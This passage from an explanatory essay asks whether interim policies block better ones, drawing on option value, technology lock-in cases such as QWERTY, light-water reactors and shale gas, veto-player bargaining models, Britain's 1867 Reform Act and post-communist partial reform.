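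The interim measure may also be harder to get later, because a majority for it may not last. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995) analyze a business version of this problem in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, where a firm has less reason to postpone buying equipment if it expects the price to rise. Harm during the wait matters for climate policy in particular. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay can avoid irrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming.

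In the original example, waiting is worth 5 more than adopting the irreversible measure, but making the measure reversible adds 15. The design of an interim measure can therefore matter more than the choice between acting and waiting. Abel and colleagues explain that a firm that buys equipment gives up the option to buy it later but gains the option to sell it if business goes badly. The option to sell makes buying now more attractive, even if the firm would have to sell at a loss.

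Removing an interim measure usually costs something. If the legislature has to pay 20 to remove it before adopting the alternative, the interim measure is worth 25, the same as waiting. If removal costs less, adopting the interim measure is better than waiting. Legislators can reduce the cost in advance, for example by giving the measure an expiry date.

Policy-makers may not know whether they will be able to remove the measure at all. Its value is then 35 minus 15 times the chance that it becomes permanent, so it is better than waiting as long as that chance is below two thirds. For policies that can be larger or smaller, Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds that policy-makers should start smaller if they might be unable to cut the policy back later, and larger if they might be unable to expand it.

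Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the project. Later economists found exceptions when neither condition holds, but *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that these are special cases and probably unimportant in practice.

Few estimates exist of how large option value is in real decisions. The OECD describes work by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, where option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than how planners valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed a small sample of 158 people about improving the water at Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated that the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement.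 The two results suggest that option value varies too much for a standard allowance to be useful.

### Estimating the two chances

To estimate p0 and p1, people must first agree on an event and a date. "Real climate action" is too vague, but "Congress enacts a cap at least as strict as the 2009 bill's by the end of 2046" is specific enough. Each person then estimates the chance of that event if the interim measure fails and if it passes. Farber warns that members of a group tend to converge on an extreme view and look for evidence that supports it. It therefore helps to ask supporters and opponents separately, in writing, before they discuss the question or see the break-even figure.

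Someone who can't give an exact probability may still be able to give a range. Farber accepts that it is easier to say a risk is between 10 and 20 percent than to say it is 15 percent. But he doubts that people who know too little to give a single estimate can reliably set the limits of a range. If those limits are guesses, using them in a calculation may only make them look more precise.

Past experience can help check p0. Suppose someone in 2009 gave a strong national cap an 80 percent chance of passing within twenty years, with the same chance each year. That estimate implies about a 25 percent chance of going seventeen years without one, compared with about 74 percent for an estimate of 30 percent. The seventeen years without a strong cap therefore favor the lower estimate by about three to one.

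People often wrongly assume that p0 is close to 100 percent, as if defeating the weak measure would ensure the strong one. In the earlier case, where I is 5, R is 20 and W is 100, suppose the interim measure halves the chance of the alternative. If p0 is 100 percent, refusing is worth 100 and adopting is worth 65. If p0 is 30 percent, refusing is worth 30 and adopting is worth 37. Two people who agree on how strongly the measure blocks the alternative can still reach opposite decisions if one is too optimistic about what happens after a refusal.

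People also leave out the harm that continues while they wait. If p0 is 40 percent and the interim measure halves it, adopting is worth 41 and refusing is worth 40. Anyone who forgets I, the 5 points of good the measure does in the meantime, will wrongly refuse the measure. Farber also describes the opposite bias, in which people give too little weight to large future losses compared with smaller, more immediate ones. That would lead them to accept interim measures too readily.

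Another error is to count effects in only one direction. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, criticize evaluations that count the new risks a regulation creates but ignore the other risks it reduces. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars reduced not only air pollution, as intended, but also deaths from accidents and suicides involving exhaust fumes.

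An opponent of an interim measure can make the same mistake by counting the supporters who will lose interest but not those whom an early success will encourage. Suppose W is 1,000, complacency lowers the strong law's chance by six percentage points, and encouragement raises it by five. The net fall of one point is below the limit of 1.9, so the interim measure is worth adopting. An opponent who counts only the fall of six points will wrongly reject it, while a supporter who counts only the rise of five will reach the right decision despite making the same kind of error.

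## Checking for blocking in technology: sunk costs and increasing returns

An estimate of how much an interim measure reduces the chance of a better one is a guess unless it is based on a mechanism. Economists have worked out several mechanisms in detail for technology, where an early product can take the market and keep it even though a rival would have served users better.

### How an inferior technology can win

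The best-known explanation comes from the economist Brian Arthur. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes two new technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call *increasing returns to adoption*. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is best for them at the time, and keep it.

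Suppose the technologies are two car engines, A and B. Half the buyers are farmers, who prefer A, and half are commuters, who prefer B. With invented numbers, a farmer's payoff starts at 20 for A and 15 for B, and a commuter's starts at 16 for A and 19 for B. Every earlier sale of an engine adds 2 to its payoff, because mechanics learn to repair it and its makers improve it.

| Buyer | Type | Earlier sales (A, B) | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
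|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commuter | 0, 0 | 16 | 19 | B |
| 2 | Farmer | 0, 1 | 20 | 17 | A |
| 3 | Commuter | 1, 1 | 18 | 21 | B |
| 4 | Commuter | 1, 2 | 18 | 23 | B |
| 5 | Commuter | 1, 3 | 18 | 25 | B |
| 6 | Farmer | 1, 4 | 22 | 23 | B |
| 7 | Farmer | 1, 5 | 22 | 25 | B |

The first five buyers follow their own tastes. The sixth is a farmer, who prefers A by 5 points, but B is now three sales ahead and that lead is worth 6 points, so the farmer buys B. Everyone after that also buys B, because each sale adds to its lead.

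Engine A would have been better for these buyers as a group. If everyone used it, the starting payoffs would average 18, compared with 17 for B. The same seven people would all have chosen A if two of the farmers had come first.

If A wins once it is *a* sales ahead and B wins once it is *b* sales ahead, A's chance of winning is *b* / (*a* + *b*). *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies this standard result for random walks to this case. Here *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, so A wins 60 percent of the time and B, the worse engine, wins the other 40 percent.

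A subsidy of 2 points would have persuaded the sixth buyer to choose A. After 100 sales of B and one of A, it would take more than 193 points to persuade a farmer to do so. Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small subsidies for the losing technology have no effect at that stage, and that one large enough to work may drive out the winning technology.

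The result depends on returns that keep increasing. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Technologies like that tend to share the market. Two technologies can also share a market if both eventually stop improving.

Arthur also assumed that nobody owns either technology. An owner of engine A who understood the table could give away the first few engines and recover the cost later. Foresight among buyers helps less, because Arthur found that expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. His model also assumes that buyers never reconsider their choices. Holehouse and Pollitt (2022), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, studied a model in which people can change their minds and found that lock-in was long-lived but temporary.

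### Where the advantage comes from

The 2 points per sale could stand for several things, which differ in how long they last and what would end them.

*Sunk capital* is money already spent that the owner can't get back. Suppose a gas plant produces electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $25 pays for building the plant and $35 for fuel and upkeep. Clean power costs $70 when the plant opens and $50 ten years later. At that point, a country with no gas plant would build clean power, but the plant's owner will keep burning gas because closing the plant saves only the $35 for fuel and upkeep.

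This delays clean power, but it may be the right decision, since replacing the plant early would waste $15 per megawatt-hour. If burning the gas also does $20 of climate damage, running the plant costs $55 in total and the country should replace it. The owner doesn't pay for the damage, so they have no reason to replace the plant. Sunk capital loses its effect when the equipment wears out.

*Learning by doing* is the fall in a technology's cost that comes from making and using it. It usually slows as the technology matures, and a rival technology can benefit if the lessons also apply to it.

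*Network effects* arise when a product is worth more to each user because others have it. Stephenson's railway gauge is an example. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it, as EH.Net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains. Nobody gains by switching alone, but people can sometimes switch together, as drivers in Sweden did when the country moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one day in 1967.

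*Redirected research* occurs when engineers and scientists work on whichever technology is selling. The neglected rival stops improving, so it falls further behind every year. This can continue after all the original equipment has worn out, and it is hard to observe because nobody can count the inventions that people would otherwise have made.

Gregory Unruh used the term *carbon lock-in* in 2000 for the way these forces combine in energy. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI growth and renewable energy, summarizes his view that infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investments together make change difficult. It also raises the question of why energy transitions ever happen if lock-in is so strong. Britain, which had burned coal for electricity since the 1880s, closed its last coal power station in 2024. Evidence that a technology is entrenched therefore doesn't prove that it will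 keep out a better one.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Margolis and Liebowitz, in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), distinguish three claims that people make when they call an outcome path-dependent.

- *First-degree path dependence* means only that an early choice has lasting effects. A country that drives on the left because it always has is no worse off for it.
- *Second-degree path dependence* means that the early choice turned out worse than an alternative and is now costly to change, but people could not have known this when they made it.
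- *Third-degree path dependence* means that people could have known a better option and had a feasible way to get it, and still ended up with the worse one.

Only third-degree path dependence supports a charge of harmful blocking. In a first-degree case there is no better solution to block. In a second-degree case the early choice blocked a better solution, but nobody could have cited that solution at the time as a reason to reject the choice. At most, people could have argued that something better might turn up, which is an argument about option value. Someone who predicts today that an interim technology will block a better one therefore has to name the better one and explain how people could get it.

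Margolis and Liebowitz argue that third-degree cases require implausible assumptions. If a better option is known and attainable, somebody should be able to profit by bringing it about, as the owner of engine A could. This argument is good for products whose benefits go to the buyer, but much weaker for clean energy, because no company can charge the world for a more stable climate.

### The keyboard

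The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of an inferior technology that won. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s to stop his typewriter's metal typebars from jamming, and Remington put the machine into production. Typists learned the layout because employers used it, and employers bought it because typists knew it, so it remained in use after jamming was no longer a problem. The economic historian Paul David, who made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard, designed in the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

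Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's tests badly designed and noted that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, Earle Strong found that QWERTY typists who got extra practice improved more than typists he had retrained on Dvorak's layout. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias in turn. Other studies put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at a few percent.

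Neil Kay went further in *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* (2013). He argued that Sholes needed to keep letters that often occur together off neighboring typebars, and that the layout did this very well. On his account, QWERTY won in the 1870s because it suited the machines, and chance played little part.

QWERTY therefore fails the third-degree test. Dvorak's keyboard did not exist when Remington chose a layout, so the original choice was second-degree at worst. By the 1930s Dvorak's layout was known, but the best evidence suggests that the gain was too small to justify retraining. Few computer users switch layouts now, although they can do so in the settings without buying anything or waiting for anyone else.

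### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations have *light-water reactors*, which use ordinary water as a coolant. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design won because of an early lead, although many people thought other designs were better. The US Navy had already done extensive work on it for submarines, which need a compact reactor, so it was well ahead when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared. American manufacturers extended that lead in the 1960s by selling power stations at fixed prices, often below cost. By the time rival designs were ready, light-water reactors were entrenched.

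The reactor case is closer to Arthur's model than the keyboard case is. Reactor builders learn a lot from each plant, and the Navy picked the design for a different purpose. But it is hard to show that a better reactor was known and attainable, because nobody had run any design commercially when the Navy chose.

Other countries also gave the rival designs serious trials later, with mixed results. Canada built and exported heavy-water reactors. Britain chose gas-cooled reactors, but the first of an advanced type, ordered in 1965, produced no power until 1983. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Supporters of light water can argue that the French recognized a better reactor, but Cowan's supporters can reply that it was better by then only because so many people had already worked on it.

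A keyboard layout doesn't improve as more people use it, so researchers can compare two layouts by training a group of typists on each and timing them. Reactor designs do improve with use, so comparing one that has had decades of development with one that has had little doesn't show which would have been better after equal effort. Arthur gave the same warning about steam cars, which lost to gasoline cars after a few gasoline models moved ahead in the late 1890s. In the reactor case, there is strong evidence of increasing returns but weak evidence of a third-degree mistake.

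### Natural gas as a bridge from coal

Natural gas is a stronger candidate, because people knew its main fault from the start. A gas-fired power station emits a little over 40 percent as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal-fired one. Supporters call gas a *bridge fuel*, which countries can burn in place of coal until clean energy is ready. The United States began replacing coal with gas on a large scale in the years after 2007, when hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, made shale gas cheap.

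Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) model the effects of cheap gas in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*. In the short run, cheap gas replaces coal and some clean power, which they estimate lowers emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5 percent. It also makes electricity cheaper, so people use 8 percent more. Emissions fall by 4.5 percent overall.

The slower effect works through research. The model has a fixed number of researchers, who work on either clean technology or fossil-fuel power plants, depending on which pays better at the time. Research also gets less productive as a field becomes crowded. If g and f are the numbers of researchers in the clean and fossil fields, and G and F are the revenues from the equipment they improve, then, leaving subsidies aside, researchers stop moving between fields when

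(g / f)^ψ = G / F

where ψ measures the crowding. Acemoglu and colleagues set ψ at 0.5, so the ratio of researchers equals the square of the ratio of revenues. If cheap gas lowers G / F by 10 percent, g / f falls by 19 percent. Fossil-fuel plants then improve faster, which raises their revenue and attracts more researchers. This is the same feedback as in the engine example, with inventions in place of sales.

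The long-run outcome depends on how advanced clean technology is when gas becomes cheap.

- If it is advanced enough, researchers still move to clean energy and emissions still fall towards zero, but clean technology is worse than it would have been, and emissions are eventually higher than without the boom.
- If it is far behind, fossil fuels win with or without the boom.
- If it is between these levels, the country would have moved to clean energy without cheap gas and never does so with it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a *fossil-fuel trap*.

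To find out which case applies, they fitted the model to the US electricity sector in 2006 to 2010, using cost, fuel and output records from individual power plants. They represented the boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction. In the model, the research effect outweighs the early cuts in emissions by 2023, and the boom starts to raise yearly emissions. By 2100 emissions are 30 to 35 percent higher than they would have been without the boom.

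Under the energy policies of 2006 to 2020, the United States falls into the trap. It escapes, after a long delay, if the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act are permanent, but many of them were temporary.

Without the subsidies, the boom does as much harm as losing 1.5 percent of consumption every year. That figure is based on discounting future well-being by 1 percent a year, and the loss becomes a gain at rates above 2 percent. It also includes climate damage in other countries. If Americans ignore that damage, the boom is equivalent to a 0.1 percent gain in consumption.

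In the model, cheap gas always makes people better off if the government adds a carbon tax and a large enough subsidy for clean research. The best subsidy is about 70 percent without the gas boom and 25 percentage points higher in the boom's early decades. The harm therefore comes from using gas without enough support for research into the clean technology that would replace it.

### The evidence on gas and clean energy

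Acemoglu and colleagues use patent data to support their account of research. Renewable energy's share of US patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. Across 32 countries from 1978 to 2016, a 1 percent rise in the price of gas was associated with a rise of about 0.25 percent in the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents two years later.

That relationship seems too weak to explain the whole decline. Even a halving of the gas price would imply a fall of only about 16 percent in the ratio, while the US ratio fell by about 31 percent between 2006–10 and 2011–15. The estimate may be too low, because it leaves out changes that affected all countries. But green patenting also fell in France and Germany, which produced no shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that European inventors sell worldwide and that gas became easier to get in Europe too. They accept that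 inventors may also have used up the easier ideas.

In *Does the Shale Gas Revolution Hinder Clean Energy Innovation?* (2026), Lazkano, Feng and Ayasli used 337,009 patent applications from 134 countries to compare the United States, Canada and Mexico with the other countries before and after 2005, when Congress exempted fracking from a drinking-water law. The ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents fell by 1.60 in the three countries relative to the others. If shale gas also discouraged green inventors in the other countries, this comparison understates the effect.

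However, Lazkano and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the number of green or fossil-fuel patents. The ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents could have fallen mainly because fossil-fuel research grew. In that case, clean energy would have lost ground to gas, which still matters for competition between them, but the number of clean-energy inventions would not have fallen.

The model's assumption that researchers move between the two fields is also doubtful. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that very few inventors patent in both. But clean inventors did respond to the price of gas. If that price included the climate damage gas does, clean patenting would rise by about a third. So cheap gas can discourage clean research even if hardly anyone changes fields.

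The evidence on what was built is more favorable to gas as a bridge. Between 2007 and 2019, shale gas lowered US greenhouse gas emissions per person by 7.5 percent compared with a weighted mix of other countries, and the United States moved to renewable energy faster. One possible reason for the faster move is that gas plants can start quickly when the wind drops. These results don't refute the model, in which the boom also lowers emissions until about 2023, but they do count against the idea that gas simply kept renewables off the grid.

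Acemoglu and colleagues tested a version of their model in which gas and renewables work together as a single source. Emissions fell further in the short run, but clean research still declined for reasonable parameter values.

In two models from 2026, gas plants appear to both support renewables and compete with them. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) projects that gas will remain critical in 2030. Simple turbines, which mostly provide backup, typically run at under 15 percent of capacity in 39 states, leaving most of the market to other sources. Combined-cycle plants, which supply steady power, run at over 40 percent in 40 states and take up a good deal of the market.

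In *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026), the best plan for a grid includes more wind and solar when gas plants take longer to build. The largest shift comes when gas plant construction time rises from three years to four, longer than a wind farm takes to build. Even at six years, the plan includes no new coal or nuclear plants. At least in that model, clean power mostly replaces the gas plants that don't get built.

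Gas comes closer to third-degree path dependence than keyboards or reactors do. The fault was known, wind and solar power already existed, and governments could have paid for more research, though they may not have chosen to. The evidence counts more against using cheap gas without a research policy than against gas itself, since refusing the gas would have meant burning more coal for years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

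People usually know less about a new technology's faults than they did about those of gas. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that considered dust from unpaved roads the most serious problem with cars. Dust was the problem people could see, and paving the roads solved it.

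The dilemma helps explain why second-degree cases are common and third-degree ones are hard to prove, since the knowledge that would make an early choice a mistake often comes from living with its results. The dilemma also limits what critics can ask for, because they can't usefully ask people to wait for certainty if only wide use reveals the faults. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply, and to look actively for errors while they were still cheap to fix.

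The dilemma is weaker when a small trial can reveal the fault, or when the fault is known at the start, as with carbon dioxide from gas. In either case, claiming that nobody could have known about the fault is a poor excuse for building equipment that will last forty years.

### Signs to look for in a new case

- Critics can name a better technology that already works at some scale and say what it would cost. If they can only say that something better may come along, they have an argument for flexibility but not for refusal.
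- The interim technology gets cheaper or more useful with each adoption, and its rival would too if people used it. Rising costs, as with dam sites, suggest that the two will share the market.
- The subsidy needed to persuade the next buyer to choose the rival is growing. In the engine example it went from 2 points to more than 193.
- The two technologies need the same researchers, factories or grid connections. Counts of patents and projects are better evidence than ratios, which can fall while clean research holds steady.
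- The equipment will outlast the expected wait for the better option. A plant that lasts forty years is a larger obstacle than one that will wear out in ten.
- Users can't switch alone, and no adapter or common switching date is available.
- Most of the better option's benefits go to people who don't buy it, so no company can profit by rescuing it.
- The interim technology's use stays high as the better one grows. Gas plants that run for fewer hours each year are becoming backup, while plants that run as much as before are still competitors.

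## Checking for blocking in politics: new winners and satisfied veto players

An interim law can block a better one even when no long-lived equipment, such as a power plant, has to wear out first. It may satisfy someone whose consent the better law needs, or it may create a group that profits from leaving the reform unfinished. Political scientists have studied the first mechanism with a formal model and the second with a well-known comparison of countries.

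### A bargain that becomes the next status quo

A *veto player* is a person or body that can keep the status quo by refusing consent, such as a second chamber of parliament or the legislator with the deciding vote. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a proposer makes an offer to a veto player, who either accepts it or keeps the status quo. An election may then replace one or both of them. In the second period, whoever holds the two roles bargains again, with the law from the first period as the new status quo.

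Laws are points on a line, and each player has an ideal point. A veto player accepts any proposal that is no farther from its ideal than the status quo is. The farther the status quo is from that ideal, the wider the range of laws the proposer can pass. If the veto player's ideal is 0, the proposer can move the law as far as −1 when the status quo is 1, and as far as −4 when it is 4.

Suppose lower numbers mean a stricter climate law. The status quo is 1, and a reformer with the power to propose wants −6. Today's veto player is a centrist who wants 0, so the strictest law that can pass now is −1. After the election, the veto player will be either a supporter of reform, who wants −2, or an opponent, who wants +2. The power to propose may also pass to an opponent of reform, who wants +6.

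| Next proposer | Next veto player | Law if the reformer takes −1 now | Law if the reformer holds at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer (−6) | Ally (−2) | −3 | −5 |
| Reformer (−6) | Opponent (+2) | −1 | 1 |
| Opponent (+6) | Ally (−2) | −1 | 1 |
| Opponent (+6) | Opponent (+2) | 5 | 3 |

The first row shows how the weak law blocks a stricter one. Once the law is at −1, the ally is only one point from its ideal and will accept nothing stricter than −3. If the law is still at 1, the ally is three points away and will accept −5. The weak law therefore blocks −5 but not −3, so a campaigner who would be content with −3 has no reason to refuse the weak law.

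In the two middle rows, the proposer and the veto player want to move the law in opposite directions, so it stays where it is and an early gain is safe. In the last row, the early gain backfires because a veto player who wants +2 dislikes −1 more than 1, and the new proposer can use that to push the law further back. Buisseret and Bernhardt conclude that reformers have a reason to hold back when they expect the next proposer and veto player to be on the same side, whichever side that is. When they expect deadlock, they should take what they can get now.

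### When holding out pays

Suppose the reformer is sure to keep the power to propose, and the next veto player is an ally with probability q. Buisseret and Bernhardt measure each player's loss as the square of the distance between the law and the player's ideal. Let w be the weight of the second period relative to the first.

Taking −1 costs the reformer 25 in the first period, then 9 with an ally or 25 with an opponent. Holding at 1 costs 49 in the first period, then 1 with an ally or 49 with an opponent. Holding out is better when

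49 + w(49 − 48q) < 25 + w(25 − 16q)

which simplifies to

w(32q − 24) > 24

If q is 75 percent or less, the left side is never positive, so holding out is never better, however much the reformer cares about the future. If q is 90 percent, holding out is better only if w is above 5. Even if an ally is certain, w has to be above 3. A value that high might be reasonable if the first law would last two years and the second would then last more than six.

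These thresholds are high partly because squaring the distances gives bad outcomes more weight. If the reformer's loss were simply the distance, holding out could be the better choice once q passed 50 percent, and if an ally were certain, w would only have to be above 1. Two reformers who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about the weak law because one is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

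The reformer can also propose something between −1 and 1. When q is 100 percent and w is 3, taking −1 and holding at 1 both give a total loss of 52. Proposing 0 reduces the loss to 48, because it brings a small gain now and still leaves −4 within reach. A smaller step than −1 can be the best choice once q is above 62.5 percent, while refusing any change is best only if q is above 87.5 percent. So even in a model designed to explain why reformers hold back, refusing all change is best only under narrow conditions.

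People in the same movement may also value the future differently. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, lawyers working with the NAACP, a civil rights organization, would not settle for better segregated schools, even where local families might have. Buisseret and Bernhardt recount how Derrick Bell, an NAACP lawyer in Mississippi, advised a community whose segregated school the local authorities had closed. He warned that the community would get support for a full desegregation suit, but not for an attempt only to reopen the school. The families had to endure the wait, while much of the benefit of a victory would go to people elsewhere.

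### What the model leaves out

Buisseret and Bernhardt assume that today's law has no effect on who holds power later. They acknowledge that this can be wrong, citing Margaret Thatcher's "right to buy" policy, which let public housing tenants buy their homes and may have changed their views on redistribution. They leave such effects out to isolate the bargaining effect, and note that a society's makeup usually changes slowly.

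Small effects of this kind can reverse the decision. Suppose w is 6 and q is 90 percent, so that holding out is slightly better than taking −1. If passing the weak law raised the chance of an ally from 90 to 96 percent, perhaps because it created jobs in clean energy, taking the law would be better. If the weak law made an ally less likely, the case for refusing it would be stronger than in the model.

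In the basic model, the veto player also doesn't look ahead. A far-sighted centrist who expected the reformer to face an ally next time would fear ending up with −5. If the centrist weighted both periods equally, it would prefer a law of −3 in both periods, for a total loss of 18, to a law of 1 followed by −5, for a total loss of 26. The reformer could then get −3 immediately and would have less reason to wait. In a fuller version of the analysis, Buisseret and Bernhardt show that such foresight can leave the centrist worse off, because the reformer can exploit its fear.

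A single line is also too simple for many real bills. The 2009 climate bill would have capped emissions and taken powers away from the Environmental Protection Agency, which is hard to describe as a move in one direction. The model leaves out the public too, so it can't represent TheClean.org's fear that voters would lose interest, a possibility researchers have studied in experiments.

Buisseret and Bernhardt's model implies that proposers hold back more as the next election approaches, so legislative activity should be highest at the start of a term. As evidence, they report that between 1974 and 2013, members of the US Congress introduced about 35 percent of their bills in the first four months of each two-year session and almost 70 percent in the first year. But bills that haven't passed expire at the end of the session, so members would have a good reason to introduce them early even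 if the model were wrong.

### Why an opponent of reform may offer some

The same bargaining can lead an opponent of reform to propose a weak law. Suppose the opponent who wants +6 is in power today but expects a reformer and an ally to take over. Leaving the law at 1 would let them move it to −5, while conceding −1 now would let them move it only to −3.

The opponent's loss is 25 + 121w if it does nothing and 49 + 81w if it concedes, so it does better to concede whenever w is above 0.6. That threshold is far below 3, the value above which a reformer certain of an ally would prefer holding out to accepting −1. When w is 4 and the players can choose any point between −1 and 1, the reformer does best to propose 0.4, while the opponent does best to propose −1, which is more reform.

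Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that such reversals occur when reformers and their allies are both more likely than not to hold power next, provided that today's proposers care enough about the future. For a campaigner, an industry's sudden support for regulation may therefore be a sign that the industry expects a stricter law if it does nothing. But the industry's forecast could be wrong, and it might have other motives, such as wanting the same rules for its competitors.

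### The Second Reform Act of 1867

Buisseret and Bernhardt's main historical example is Britain's Second Reform Act. In 1866 the Conservatives joined dissident Liberals to defeat a Liberal bill that would have given more people the vote. The Conservatives then formed a minority government and the next year passed an Act that enfranchised about four times as many people as the Liberal bill would have. Gallagher (1980), in *The Second Reform Movement, 1848-1867*, calls the Act conservative because it was "an early concession to public opinion" that delayed further change.

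Historians disagree about whether the Conservatives planned it that way. *Trust the people?* (The Spectator, 1967), a review of two books published around the Act's centenary, describes the rival accounts. Conservatives used to say that Benjamin Disraeli, who led the party in the House of Commons, had long had faith in the people. Liberals credited their own leader, William Gladstone, because they thought the government had to accept his amendments to stay in office. The historian Royden Harrison credited popular protest, because eleven days after a demonstration in Hyde Park, Disraeli accepted an amendment adding 400,000 potential voters. F. B. Smith thought Disraeli wanted to stay in office and divide the Liberals, and didn't much care what the bill contained.

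The account closest to the model is Maurice Cowling's *1867 Disraeli, Gladstone and Revolution* (1967), which argued that earlier historians had overrated the strength of the Radicals. Cowling thought the Conservatives were trying to take over the political center and to control how Parliament redrew the constituencies. The prime minister, Lord Derby, had said that the constituency changes in the Liberal bill meant "the extinction of the Conservative party." On this view, the Conservatives gave way on who could vote in order to keep control of the constituency changes, which mattered more to them. A single line can't represent that trade, but their motive matches the one in the model, because they acted before a rival could impose worse terms.

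Robert Saunders gives more evidence that politicians intended the Act to stop further change. Reviews in History's *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, a review of his 2011 book with his reply, explains that governments introduced five reform bills between 1852 and 1866 and passed none. Most members of Parliament accepted some extension of the vote, but they saw reform as a way to prevent democracy and wanted a "resting place," a principle they could defend against later demands. Saunders also thinks Disraeli wanted to end the Liberals' reputation as the only friends of popular government, a motive the model leaves out.

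The Act did not go as the Conservatives had planned. They had meant to exclude people who paid their local taxes through a landlord, but gave way while the bill was in the Commons. They also lost the next election in 1868, although they won in 1874. In *The Political Consequences of Franchise Extension*, Berlinski and Dewan (2011) calculated that the wider franchise increased the number of voters in England, Scotland and Wales by 97 percent, but when they compared constituencies they found no evidence that it changed support for the Liberals.

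The evidence that politicians wanted to block further reform is therefore better than the evidence that the Act did so. The gap of nearly 20 years before the next extension doesn't show that the Act caused the delay, and Parliament had gone 35 years without a major extension before 1867. UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884* explains that the next extension, in 1884, gave voters in the counties the same rights that the 1867 Act had given voters in the towns. To someone who wanted equal treatment for rural workers, the 1867 Act looks more like a step towards that goal than an obstacle to it.

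Rohner and Saia's *Ballot or Bullet* compared British cities where the Act enfranchised different numbers of people and found evidence that it reduced unrest. This would fit with the concession having satisfied people who might have fought for more, but new voters may also have stopped rioting because they could now press their demands at elections.

### Early winners in the post-communist economies

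In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, partial reform changes what people will accept but not what they want. In *Winners Take All* (1998), Hellman studied people whose interests came from the partial reform itself. He compared the countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union as they replaced central planning with markets after communism.

Hellman found that the main resistance to market reforms came from people who had already done well. Managers who had become owners stripped their firms of assets, bankers opposed measures to stabilize prices, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions. Most economists had expected the danger to come from workers and pensioners, who would vote the reformers out because the reforms would close factories and raise prices before bringing any benefits. The usual advice was therefore to shield governments from voters until conditions improved.

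Oil exports show how this worked. In an example with invented prices, a government frees foreign trade but keeps oil at $20 a barrel at home while it sells for $100 abroad. A manager who can buy at the domestic price and export makes $80 a barrel. The manager supported the first reform and doesn't want communism back, but would lose this profit if the government freed the domestic price. Economists call income like this a *rent*, because it comes from a distortion in the market.

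If people who earn such rents can veto further changes, the country stays in what Hellman called a *partial reform equilibrium*. Most people would gain from finishing the reforms, but each would gain only a little. The people who benefit from stopping halfway are few and have a lot to lose, so they find it easier to organize.

Hellman divided the countries not affected by war into four groups, using World Bank scores for the freeing of prices, foreign trade and private business. He measured how uneven each country's reforms were by calculating the variance in its European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ratings for nine kinds of reform. A country that had privatized its factories but not reformed its banks would have a high variance. The two intermediate groups had the most uneven reforms, the largest increases in inequality and the deepest falls in output.

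| Group | Rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in GDP, 1989 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 18% | 19.4% |
| High intermediate reformers | 43% | 35.2% |
| Low intermediate reformers | 53% | 43% |
| Slow reformers | 30% | 28.3% |

The inequality figures are percentage increases in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. In Russia the coefficient doubled, and the share of income going to the richest fifth rose by 20 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.8 points among the advanced reformers.

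Voters were less of an obstacle than economists had feared. They removed reform governments in six of the eleven countries in the top two groups, but the World Bank scores show only two reversals from 1989 to 1994, both small. By the end of 1995, countries in those groups had changed their chief executive about three and a half times on average, while the two groups that reformed least averaged no more than one change. Across the countries, reform correlated with political rights (0.78) and with the size of governing coalitions (0.72). Hellman concluded that reformers should give the losers more say, because the losers can keep the winners from halting reform at the point that suits them. Slantchev (2005) points out in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* that the older theory implies the opposite.

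### How strong the evidence is

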